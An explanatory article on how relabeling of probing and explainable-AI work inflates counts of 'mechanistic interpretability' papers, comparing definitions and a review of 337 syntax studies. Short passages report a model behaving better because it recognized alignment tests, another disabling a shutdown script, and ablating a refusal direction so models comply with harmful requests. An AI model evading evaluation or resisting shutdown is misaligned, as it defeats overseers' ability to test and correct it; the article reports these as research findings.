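# Relabeling of probing and explainability research as mechanistic interpretability

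## How a change of label can look like growth

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. The number of papers that use the name has risen steeply since 2022. Some come from people new to the subject, and others from people who had spent years studying the insides of neural networks under other names, such as probing or explainable AI, before calling the work mechanistic. A keyword search counts both alike. Relabeling means calling work "mechanistic" that researchers would have done the same way under another name. How much of the rise is relabeling is an open question, so the number of papers alone doesn't show how much the research has grown.

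### Four names for overlapping work

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. When the network processes an input, each layer computes more numbers, called activations. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so engineers can build a working model without knowing how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), states that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability research tries to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does.

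Probing is a way to test whether a network's activations carry a given piece of information. For example, a researcher runs the network over sentences with known parts of speech, saves the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the part of speech from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is present in that layer. But the probe only reads the network and never alters it, so a good score doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Probing developed in natural language processing (NLP), the study of human language by computer, and according to Barez and colleagues, it flourished between 2016 and 2019.

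BERTology is research that applied probes and related methods to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and to its relatives. BERT is a transformer, the design behind most language models since. Its attention mechanism, which sets how strongly each word draws on the others, gave researchers new data to plot. They asked which layers handle grammar, whether attention follows the syntax of a sentence, and whether a map of attention counts as an explanation. BERTology is part of a wider academic field, NLP interpretability, which had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and its own track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2020.

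Explainable AI (XAI) is much broader than mechanistic interpretability (MI) and usually starts from a model's output. Someone who uses a model in medicine or law wants to know why it gave a particular answer, and many XAI methods score how much each input feature mattered. For images, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the prediction. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) summarize the usual distinction as "why?" (explainability) versus "how?" (interpretability). They still classify MI as one approach within XAI, so even the field's outer boundary depends on who defines it.

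Mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers try to recover the algorithm that a network runs. In one image classifier, a neuron that responds to cars gets strong input from neurons that detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and neurons that detect wheels in the lower part. These neurons and the weights between them form a circuit, a small part of the network that does an identifiable job. A common tool for studying language models is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a normal input and stores the activations, runs it on a corrupted input that makes it answer wrongly, and then repeats the corrupted run with one stored activation put back. If the right answer returns, that activation helped produce it.

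### Where the label came from

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while leading interpretability work at OpenAI. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the word, traces the term's first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles published in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. The thread studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, and Distill's introduction proposed to "simply go through the model, neuron by neuron". The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), contrasted this approach with most interpretability work, which aimed at simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. According to a note at the end of the essay, Olah first tried to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018. A later article in the thread,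 *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), described understanding a network as a little like reverse engineering a compiled computer program, a comparison that has lasted.

In 2020 machine learning mostly meant image classification, and interpretability there mostly meant saliency maps, which were losing credibility. Critics had found, for instance, that some methods produced maps that hardly depended on the model's parameters. Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint a 2024 post in which Olah recalls a senior colleague at Google Brain remarking that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had put the colleague off interpretability, and Olah wanted a new term to get such people to look again. Olah tells much the same story in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, a November 2024 episode with several guests from the AI company Anthropic, and says the term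 was meant to "draw that divide". Olah adds that it has since become an umbrella term, and that one might see probing as part of it, though not everyone who does probing would identify with MI.

The label was first used to distinguish one kind of work from another. That distinction was fair in computer vision. Voss and colleagues believed that nobody before the Circuits project had mapped weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms, and Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new to that field. Olah and others then moved to Anthropic, and from late 2021 their articles dealt with language models. By then, NLP researchers had been linking the behaviour of language models to particular layers, neurons and attention heads for about five years. The term therefore entered a field that already had many similar papers, and researchers there could adopt it without changing much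 else.

### Five ways for the count to rise

New researchers are the obvious source of growth. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains people in AI safety, as a key way for people from outside machine learning to enter the field since 2021. They also quote Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who asked researchers not yet in a PhD program what excited them most and found that they overwhelmingly answered mechanistic interpretability. If these people write papers that nobody would otherwise have written, the field has grown in the ordinary sense.

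Established researchers may also change their methods. A group that used to publish probes might start altering the activations and observing how the output changes. By Barez and colleagues' criteria, this step makes a probe mechanistic, since a plain probe shows only what someone can decode from the activations. This too is growth in the subject, although no new person has joined and some other topic has probably lost a paper.

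In the simplest case of relabeling, a group runs the same kind of probe as before but puts "mechanistic" in the paper's title. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many NLP interpretability researchers adopted the term to signal that they were part of the MI conversation. The incentives they describe are straightforward, since students need advisors and funders need people to fund.

Sometimes other people relabel work long after it is finished. Barez and colleagues write that much earlier research "can also be considered part of MI's history", with examples going back to Geoffrey Hinton's work of 1986. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that probing is far older than MI and that authors now often class it as a mechanistic method. Counting old papers as MI is also relabeling, since the work itself has not changed. This happens in surveys and hand-sorted counts, because a keyword search cannot find a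 phrase that an old paper lacks. Counting each old paper under its original year raises the early totals and makes growth look slower, but comparing the total in a recent survey with the total in an older, stricter one makes growth look faster.

Finally, a field can appear to grow when existing work moves to venues that research databases cover. Until mid-2023, most MI research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that little of it reached preprint servers or academic venues, and some people in the community argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI capabilities. In the slides for their talk on the paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first self-described MI work at an academic conference to 2023, at the machine learning conference ICLR. Research databases do not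 list forum posts, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out, so when a community starts publishing papers instead of posts, the databases show more research even if the community is doing no more than before. This differs from relabeling because the work usually had the MI label already.

The borders between these cases are less clear than the list suggests. Relabeling is a property of the work, not the person. If a student starts a PhD in 2024 and writes the probing paper that the same lab would have produced in 2019, but calls it mechanistic interpretability, the student is a new researcher and the paper is relabeled. A probing paper with one patching experiment added at the end could be classified either way. Whether a paper is relabeled depends on what its authors would have done if the label had not existed, and a title or abstract seldom settles that.

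### The arithmetic of a label count

A little algebra separates the main effects. Fix a definition of the subject, and let M be the number of papers in a given year that meet it, whatever they call themselves. Let a be the adoption rate, the share of those papers that use the label. Then aM papers are both on the subject and labelled. Now come at the same papers from the search box. A search for the label returns L papers, the label count, and a share p of them are on the subject, which makes pL. The two products describe the same set of papers, so pL = aM, and therefore

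L = aM/p.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka ran into two problems, corresponding to a and p, when they searched research databases. The first, which they call exclusion, is that some relevant papers never use the term. These make up a share 1 − a of the subject. The second, which they call broadness, is that some papers use the term but concern something else. These make up a share 1 − p of the hits. Biology, physics and engineering have mechanistic explanations of their own, and a search of the medical database PubMed returned mostly papers about those.

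Between an earlier year (1) and a later year (2), the label count grows by the product of three ratios:

L₂/L₁ = (M₂/M₁) × (a₂/a₁) × (p₁/p₂).

The label count can grow much faster than the work. In an invented example, M rises from 200 papers to 400, a rises from 10% to 40%, and p stays at 1, so every hit is on the subject.

| Invented figures | Earlier year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
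| Papers on the subject (M) | 200 | 400 | ×2 |
| Adoption rate (a) | 10% | 40% | ×4 |
| Label count (L) | 20 | 160 | ×8 |

The label count grew eightfold because the amount of work doubled and the share of it carrying the label quadrupled. If, in addition, one in five search hits in the later year were off the subject, p would fall to 0.8, the search would return 200 papers, and the growth would look tenfold.

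No single percentage of the 140 extra hits can be attributed to relabeling. The growth in M alone would have added 20 hits with a held at 10%, and the rise in a alone would have added 60 with M held at 200. The remaining 60 exist only because both rose, and any rule for dividing them is arbitrary, a problem that using ratios avoids.

A more serious problem is that the adoption rate a can rise without anyone renaming anything. Suppose that established researchers still write 200 papers in the later year and still use the label in 10% of them, which gives 20 hits. Newcomers write the other 200 and use it in 70%, which gives 140. The total is again 160 and the adoption rate is again 40%, even though established researchers use the label no more than before. The fourfold factor is therefore pure relabeling only if the papers behind it would have existed anyway under another name. If newcomers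 use the label more than established researchers do, the rise in a overstates relabeling. Distinguishing relabeling from the arrival of newcomers requires following individual researchers over time as well as counting papers.

The result also depends on the definition used for M. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of "mechanistic" in current use, the widest of which covers all of interpretability, and each would give a different M and a different a for the same year. A keyword search gives only L. To get the other terms, someone has to choose a definition and then read papers both with and without the label.

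People do draw conclusions from L, so the effort is worth making. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite rising publication counts as evidence that the field is rapidly gaining traction. A charity deciding whether MI still needs money, or a student deciding whether it is already crowded, could reason from the same kind of curve. In the invented example, they would believe that research had grown eightfold when it had doubled. They would also misjudge the starting point, because the search missed 180 of the 200 papers from the earlier year. Similarly, someone who looks for prior work by its current name will miss most of the work that predates the name, and may repeat it.

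Relabeling matters somewhat more for AI safety. Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow. To the extent that a steep rise in MI papers reflects older work under a new name, it is not evidence that researchers are catching up, because they already had that understanding when the gap was measured.

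## Which papers pass the competing definitions of "mechanistic"

Nobody can count how many older papers took the new name without first deciding which papers it fits, and researchers disagree about that. Under the strictest definition in circulation, hardly any published work is mechanistic interpretability. Under the loosest, all interpretability research is. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort current usage into four senses:

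- The narrow technical definition is "a technical approach to understanding neural networks through their causal mechanisms".
- The broad technical definition covers "any research that describes the internals of a model, including its activations or weights".
- The narrow cultural definition covers "any research originating from the MI community".
- The broad cultural definition covers "any research in the field of AI—especially LM—interpretability", where LM stands for language model.

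They also describe a still narrower technical definition, which requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output.

Definitions are easier to compare on particular papers. Here are six well-known ones:

- John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's structural probe (2019) tests whether a simple geometric mapping can recover a sentence's syntax tree from a language model's activations.
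- Kevin Clark and colleagues (2019) looked at BERT's attention and found that parts of it line up with syntax.
- Jesse Vig and colleagues (2020) used causal mediation analysis to score how much individual neurons and attention heads contribute to a model's output.
- Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", these attention heads find an earlier "A", attend to what followed it, and so help the model predict "B".
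- Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023), also at Anthropic, trained a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The hope is that each feature stands for one concept.
- Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusals in chat models to a single direction in the activations. Without that direction the models stop refusing harmful requests, and with more of it they refuse harmless ones.

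### Tests of cause and effect

To pass the narrow technical definition, a paper has to show that something inside the network helps to produce the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give a common measure, the indirect effect of a component z:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input and m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a certain word. The component's normal value is z₁, and z₂ is the value the researcher replaces it with. If m barely changes, the researcher has found no evidence that the component matters for that input, even if a probe can extract a lot of information from the component.

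The paper by Vig and colleagues passes because its scores come from interventions of this kind. The paper by Arditi and colleagues also passes, since they removed and added the refusal direction. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves use induction heads as an example of a causal mechanism. The structural probe paper and the attention study fail because both report correlations.

Sparse autoencoders are a borderline case. Mueller and colleagues class the method as correlational, but a researcher can switch the features it finds on and off and see how the output changes. A paper that includes this step arguably passes.

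A successful probe establishes only the first of the three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to intervene on the activations so that the model mistakes an input for one that has the property.

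The end-to-end definition is much harder to meet. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute it to Mueller and colleagues and to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023). In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network. The researcher then gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input, does the same to the matching part of the network, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. The more often they agree, the better the algorithm describes the network.

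None of the six papers gives a complete path. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads leave unexplained how the model recognizes a repeating two-token pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B". Similarly, the refusal direction does not explain how a model recognizes a harmful request or how the direction turns into the words of a refusal. The requirement is easier to meet in very small models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of an explanation that matches a network step by step is Neel Nanda and colleagues' 2023 study of a network that does modular arithmetic.

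The end-to-end definition makes more sense as a goal for the field than as a test of which papers belong in it. Geiger and colleagues cite Vig's paper as mechanistic interpretability, and Mueller and colleagues describe a full causal graph as the field's main challenge, not as a requirement for inclusion. It would therefore be unfair to say that the causal researchers want to exclude everyone else.

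### Looking inside, or belonging to the community

Around the end of November 2025, Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks in favour of more tractable safety problems. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda argued for checking such work against objective tasks on today's models.

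An appendix to the post defines "mechanistic" as concerning a model's internals (its weights and activations) and "interpretability" as concerning understanding or explaining a model's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is work that fits both definitions. All six papers qualify, although the structural probe and the attention study reveal more about what a model represents than about what it does.

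Under this definition, the purpose of the work matters as well as the method. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The paper classes this work as mechanistic but not interpretability, because the researchers used the model's internals mainly to control it. By the same logic, a probe counts as mechanistic interpretability when a scientist uses it to explain a model, but not when a company runs it to catch misuse.

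The team deliberately chose a wide definition. They point out in a footnote that sparse autoencoders are about representations, not mechanisms, and leave too much error to count as reverse engineering. But many people in the mechanistic interpretability community work on them, so a definition that excluded that work would not describe what the community does.

Calderon and Reichart (2024) use a different definition in their NLP survey, *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*. They separate probing, which relates a model's input to its internal states, from mechanistic interpretability, which explains the functions of internal components. They class patching and sparse autoencoders as mechanistic interpretability, and attention as feature attribution, alongside saliency methods. They had a language model sort about 2,000 papers by this scheme, and it agreed with human experts more than 90% of the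 time. This shows that a definition can be applied consistently, though another team could apply a different one just as consistently.

Saphra and Wiegreffe apply the narrow cultural definition by looking at how a paper's lead authors entered the field. The structural probe, the attention study and the mediation study came from the NLP side, and the other three papers from the mechanistic interpretability side. This definition can admit work that fails all the technical ones. For example, Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning but did not examine its activations. They concluded that conflicting instructions had confused the model, and fixed the problem by rewording the prompt.

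The broad cultural definition would also include that study and methods such as LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it.

### What the philosophers would exclude

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions. An explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the neural network and not the software around it; ontic, meaning the things it refers to really exist; causal-mechanistic; and falsifiable.

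Their example of a heated metal rod shows what the causal-mechanistic condition adds. The law "All metals expand when heated" correctly predicts that the rod will expand, but a mechanistic explanation would describe how the atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart.

These conditions rule out reading a model's chain of thought, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat as an explanation of the whole system, and concept-based interpretability, which they say is not causal-mechanistic. The conditions would also exclude some work on the usual subjects of mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a non-ontic explanation comes from a 2023 paper by Varma and colleagues on grokking, which is when a network suddenly starts to generalize late in training. The explanation relied on a hypothesized measure of how efficient different circuits are. Read literally, the requirement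 of a causal chain without gaps would also exclude all six test papers. If part of a chain is enough, about the same papers pass as under the narrow technical definition.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, care less about which method a researcher uses than about how the parts of an investigation fit together. They follow the example of biology, where scientists break a system into functions, locate the parts responsible, and put the system back together to check the result. The Distill researchers did this for a curve-detecting circuit of about 50,000 parameters. After working out its structure, one of them set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, likewise describes mechanistic explanation as decomposition, localization and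 recomposition.

On Kästner and Crook's view, a one-off use of LIME is not mechanistic interpretability, but a probe can be if it belongs to a larger investigation. They cite a 2020 article by Manning, Clark, Hewitt and others, which brought together the structural probe and the attention study. They also include representation engineering, a way of locating high-level concepts in a model, even though its inventors presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Their criterion suits research programmes better than single papers, so it is awkward to use for counting papers.

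*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the most inclusive of the philosophical accounts. It defines the field by its search for mechanisms, which would exclude purely descriptive work and explanations written for non-specialists. But its footnotes extend the label to earlier and parallel work in NLP and computer vision, and "happily" to older explainable AI with similar aims. It is therefore unclear whether an ordinary probe qualifies, since it belongs to the earlier NLP work but describes a model without finding a mechanism.

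### The six papers side by side

Few of these authors rule on all six papers, so many of the verdicts below follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Definition | Structural probe | BERT's attention | Causal mediation | Induction heads | Sparse autoencoder | Refusal direction | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete causal path from input to output | No | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
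| Causal mechanism among internal representations | No | No | Yes | Yes | Borderline | Yes | 3–4 |
| Any study of weights or activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Work by the MI community | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| All interpretability research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Explains the function of internal components | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4–5 |
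| Model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable | No | No | Partly | Partly | Borderline | Partly | 0–4 |
| Part of a coordinated search for functional organization | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5–6 |
| Search for mechanisms, with earlier work included | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4–6 |

The number of papers that pass ranges from none to all six, depending on the definition. Three papers clearly pass the causal definition and three pass the community definition, but they are not the same three. Vig and colleagues ran causal experiments but were not part of the mechanistic interpretability community, while Bricken and colleagues were part of it but used a method whose causal status is in doubt.

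The choice of definition also changes the share p of labeled papers that are on the subject. Suppose all six papers used the label and a keyword search found them all. Under the broad technical definition, p would be 100%. Under the narrow technical definition, it would be 50%, or 67% with the autoencoder included. If many probing papers then adopted the label, the adoption rate a would rise under the broad definition, while p would fall under the narrow one.

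### Inconsistent borders and a drifting term

Researchers have trouble applying even their own distinctions. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the ROME paper, to which he credited the technique. In that paper, Meng and colleagues located and edited facts in a language model. One could defend the distinction because ROME's main purpose was to edit the model, but a keyword search or a hurried annotator probably wouldn't reproduce it.

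The same happens with other methods. Calderon and Reichart classify the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into predictions of the next word, as mechanistic interpretability, while Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss it together with probing. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from saliency maps, but the community has since adopted gradient-based attribution, a closely related method. Barez and colleagues list probing separately from "Mechanistic Interpretability Methods" in their overview of the landscape, then give it a long section among the methods they survey.

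*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey cited here, used to call its subject "causal interpretability" in its subtitle, but is now listed with a subtitle that calls it "mechanistic interpretability". The earlier text said the two overlapped significantly but not completely.

Some of the confusion comes from a change in meaning over time. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that explains older usage to newcomers, quotes papers from November 2022 and January 2023 in which "mechanistic interpretability" meant reverse engineering a network into parts that people can understand. According to the post, the term now means any technique that looks at a model's internals to understand, explain or predict its behaviour. People now call the older project "ambitious mech interp". What they now call "mech interp" used to be called "transparency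 techniques".

A commenter asked whether people really used the term "mechanistic interpretability" for things like linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, which the commenter said "seems perverse" if true. The commenter would have kept "mechanistic" for the study of mechanisms and used "interpretability" for any study of weights and activations, but half conceded the point by writing that "terminology is what it is". The reply was "Yep", with a link to the posters from the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at the machine learning conference ICML.

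A forum thread and a link to some posters are weak evidence of how common the broad usage is across the field. But two years earlier, Saphra and Wiegreffe had described the same drift, finding that many recent papers used "mechanistic" for any inspection of a model's internals. The post's author thought the change was reasonable.

### Older work under the new name

A wide enough definition of mechanistic interpretability includes research that predates the term. Barez and colleagues count work from the 1980s and 1990s as part of the field's history. Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn representations spread across many neurons, with individual neurons encoding interpretable features. In 1991 Elman used principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize data with many dimensions, to follow a small recurrent network's hidden state as it read a sentence word by word. During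 the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and colleagues extracted finite state automata, simple rule-following machines, from recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues see a similarity between that work and the recent search for circuits in language models.

The resemblance is real, but not all of this work would meet the same definitions. Elman's analysis describes how a hidden state changes, much as a probe describes what a hidden state contains, so it satisfies the broad technical definition but not the causal one. The automata come closer to explaining how a network works from start to finish.

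Mueller and colleagues say the first mechanistic interpretability study was "arguably" the 1986 paper in which Rumelhart and colleagues introduced an algorithm for backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. Rumelhart and colleagues inspected every activation and weight in their network and compared the algorithm it had learned with how a person would expect to do the task. They did not run the interventions that causal researchers now ask for, but their account of a tiny network was more complete than anything in the six modern papers. Requiring completeness might therefore favour a paper published 34 years before the term "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in public.

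### Should the definition be narrow or wide?

The best argument for a narrow definition is that claims about mechanistic interpretability need a stable subject. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to be able to ask whether certain methods can solve the problem of understanding networks. They insist that other kinds of interpretability may be just as valuable, but that researchers should "refrain from calling daffodils tulips". The LessWrong post gives an example of the confusion that a shifting definition can cause. Someone might have predicted years ago that "mech interp" would let people detect deceptive AI systems. If the writer meant a full reverse engineering of the network, a modern reader who thinks of linear probes will take the prediction as a much bolder claim, that far weaker tools would be enough.

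However, a neutral definition may be unrealistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the label now brings students and grants, which researchers stand to lose if a narrow definition excludes their work.

In support of a broad definition, Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A biologist can treat a firing neuron as a basic part or explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both explanations are equally mechanistic. This is a good reason not to require explanations in terms of single neurons or weights. It is a weaker reason to count a plain probe as mechanistic, because a plain probe identifies no cause at any level.

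*EIS II*, a post in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, argues on more practical grounds that engineers should judge tools by their results, and that a separate category for mechanistic work is arbitrary and limiting. Its example is based on a 2015 incident in which users found that a Google image classifier was labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. The post imagines two researchers working on the problem. One analyses the neurons involved, but an edit based on the analysis makes the model label gorillas as people. The other notices that the training data contains too few Black people, adds more, and mostly solves the problem. A commenter objected that young technologies sometimes need gentler treatment, as early electric cars did when they were worse than petrol cars on almost every measure. The two researchers are also invented, and one could take their story as a reason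 to ignore the label altogether.

The broad technical definition is useful for measuring relabeling, however the dispute over definitions is settled, because it covers the probing and attention studies that predate the label, which are the papers most open to renaming. It is also fairly easy to apply, since an annotator only has to check whether the researchers looked inside the model, not whether they proved a cause.

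## Probing and 337 studies of grammar in language models

Probing makes mechanistic papers harder to count than any other method does. It is older than the label, many NLP researchers used it, and it counts as mechanistic under the broad technical definition but not under the causal one. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) gives an idea of how much the count depends on whether probing is included. It sorts 337 papers on how language models handle syntax, the rules by which words combine into sentences, by method, regardless of the label each paper used.

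### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell nouns from other words, using the activations at one layer of BERT. In the smaller standard version of BERT, each word has 768 activations at that layer, written here as h. A linear probe has 768 weights of its own, w, and one extra number, b. It calculates

P(noun | h) = σ(w · h + b).

Here w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log P(correct answer), while BERT's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences, and often repeats the process for every layer to see where accuracy peaks.

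The vector w is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and the probe measures how far a word's activations lie along it. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe instead learns a transformation of that space after which the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the syntax tree.

An accuracy of 97% does not by itself show that the layer encodes parts of speech, because the probe may have learned the tags itself. Most English words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so giving every word its most common tag would be right about 90% of the time. If the activations reveal which word is present, the probe can memorize the tag that goes with it. In 2019 Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained a probe to predict it. The language model cannot have learned these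 tags, so any success comes from the probe's own memorizing. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its selectivity. A probe that scored 97% on the real tags and 92% on the random ones would have a selectivity of only five points.

A selective probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, in which the researcher removes what the probe has found:

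h′ = h − ((w · h)/(w · w)) w.

After this step, w · h′ is zero for every word, so the probe can no longer distinguish nouns from other words. Other directions may carry the same information, so the researcher trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. BERT then finishes its calculation with the altered activations. If its predictions hardly change, it was not relying on that information. Elazar and colleagues reported in 2021 that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions worsened when they removed the information about that property.

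### An old method in a new category

Barez and colleagues trace probing to a series of papers, starting in 2015, on whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's paper on linear probes followed in 2017, three years before the label "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in public.

Probing also changed before it was labeled mechanistic interpretability. In 2019 Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used a probe's weights to find individual neurons that had learned a concept. This comes closer to explaining a component than an accuracy score does, but it is still a correlation. Amnesic probing goes further by intervening on the model. Only some probing studies would therefore meet the causal definition, so a rule that includes or excludes the whole method will misclassify some of them.

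Recent surveys differ on whether probing counts as MI. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide MI into approaches that observe a network and approaches that intervene in it, and an ordinary probe fits naturally in the first group. They also describe researchers who find a circuit by patching and then use a probe to check it. Barez and colleagues write that "previously scattered research communities increasingly converged" under the MI label. Calderon and Reichart count sparse autoencoders as MI, but not probing.

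That last boundary is hard to draw from the mathematics. A standard sparse autoencoder calculates the strength of its feature number i as

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ).

A sparse autoencoder computes each feature with the same sum as a linear probe, apart from the cut-off at zero. A probe learns one direction from labelled examples of a concept the researcher chose, whereas an autoencoder learns thousands of directions without labels. Someone then looks at the inputs that activate a feature and tries to name the concept. On its own, an autoencoder is just as correlational as a probe.

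There is still a case for separating sparse autoencoders from probing, because an autoencoder is meant to account for everything in the activations, which is closer to taking a model apart than testing for one property is. Age is not a reason to separate them, because sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding research from the 1990s, as Barez and colleagues point out.

### How the review found and sorted its papers

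Graichen and colleagues wanted to know what transformers learn about syntax just from predicting words. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "syntactic knowledge" combined with terms for language models. They also took 263 articles from the reference lists of six earlier reviews and went through many of the papers that cited those reviews. This produced 636 candidates. They excluded blog posts, theses, and papers that mainly studied other kinds of network, did not test syntax or had no experiments. That left 337 papers, all of which had appeared by 31 July 2025.

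The collection leans heavily towards BERTology. BERT accounts for 30% of model uses, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Of the studies, 59% looked only at bidirectional models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides of a gap. Another 28% looked only at causal models such as GPT, which use only the words that came before, and 13% compared the two kinds. Most papers (69%) tested only English.

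Graichen and colleagues conclude that models handle parts of speech and agreement well, but do less well where syntax interacts with meaning. One example is words like "ever", which fits in "nobody has ever left" but not in "the truck has ever tipped over". On a benchmark of paired good and bad English sentences, where guessing would score 50%, the models averaged 72%.

The review divides methods into three categories. Behavioural studies look only at a model's inputs and outputs. A typical study checks whether a model gives a higher probability to "Brett knew what many waiters find" than to the same sentence with "that" in place of "what". Probing studies usually train a classifier on the model's activations. Mechanistic studies investigate the model's "internal dynamics".

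Many papers combine these approaches, so Graichen and colleagues classed a paper as "behavioural" or "probing" only if it used nothing beyond those methods. Any paper that also investigated internal dynamics was classed as "mechanistic", even if most of its experiments were probes. This rule applied regardless of how researchers labelled their own work, so the mechanistic category could include a 2020 paper by people who had never heard of MI and exclude a 2024 probing paper with "mechanistic" in its title.

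The review therefore counts studies by their content, which is rare in this subject. But its search used keywords, so it may have missed a study that traced a circuit for subject–verb agreement without mentioning "syntactic knowledge". Names for the area also vary more than the three categories suggest. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), another systematic review, calls it "linguistic interpretability" and credits the structural probe with helping to start it.

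### What the rule does to the 140

By this rule, 140 of the 337 papers (42%) are mechanistic. Graichen and colleagues write that mechanistic methods go beyond correlation by including causal interventions, but they report that only 19% of studies use interventions. They don't state whether that is 19% of all 337 papers (about 64) or of the 140 (about 27). So at least 76 of the 140 studies, and perhaps 113, examined the model's internals without changing them.

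A likely example from the collection is Clark and colleagues' 2019 study of BERT's attention. It examines internal components, so it fits the mechanistic category under this rule, but it is correlational and older than the label.

The category must include many more papers of that age. The first version of the review, from January 2026, described the mix of methods as fairly balanced from year to year, and the list of included studies has 146 entries for 2019 to 2021. Even if the mechanistic share in those years was only half the overall share, about 30 of the 140 papers would date from then. The label had hardly spread beyond Olah's circle at that time, so the reviewers applied it to those papers years later.

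Under a looser rule that included any study of a model's internals, the probing papers would also count as mechanistic. Graichen and colleagues count 147 studies that used probes, including every paper in the probing category and some in the mechanistic one. If 50 of those studies were in the mechanistic category, that would leave 97 pure probing papers and 100 behavioural ones, and 237 papers would count as mechanistic under the looser rule.

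| Rule for calling a paper mechanistic | Papers | Share of the 337 |
|---|---|---|
| Any probing or mechanistic study (assuming an overlap of 50) | 237 | 70% |
| Studies internal dynamics, as in the review | 140 | 42% |
| Uses interventions, if the 19% refers to all 337 | About 64 | 19% |
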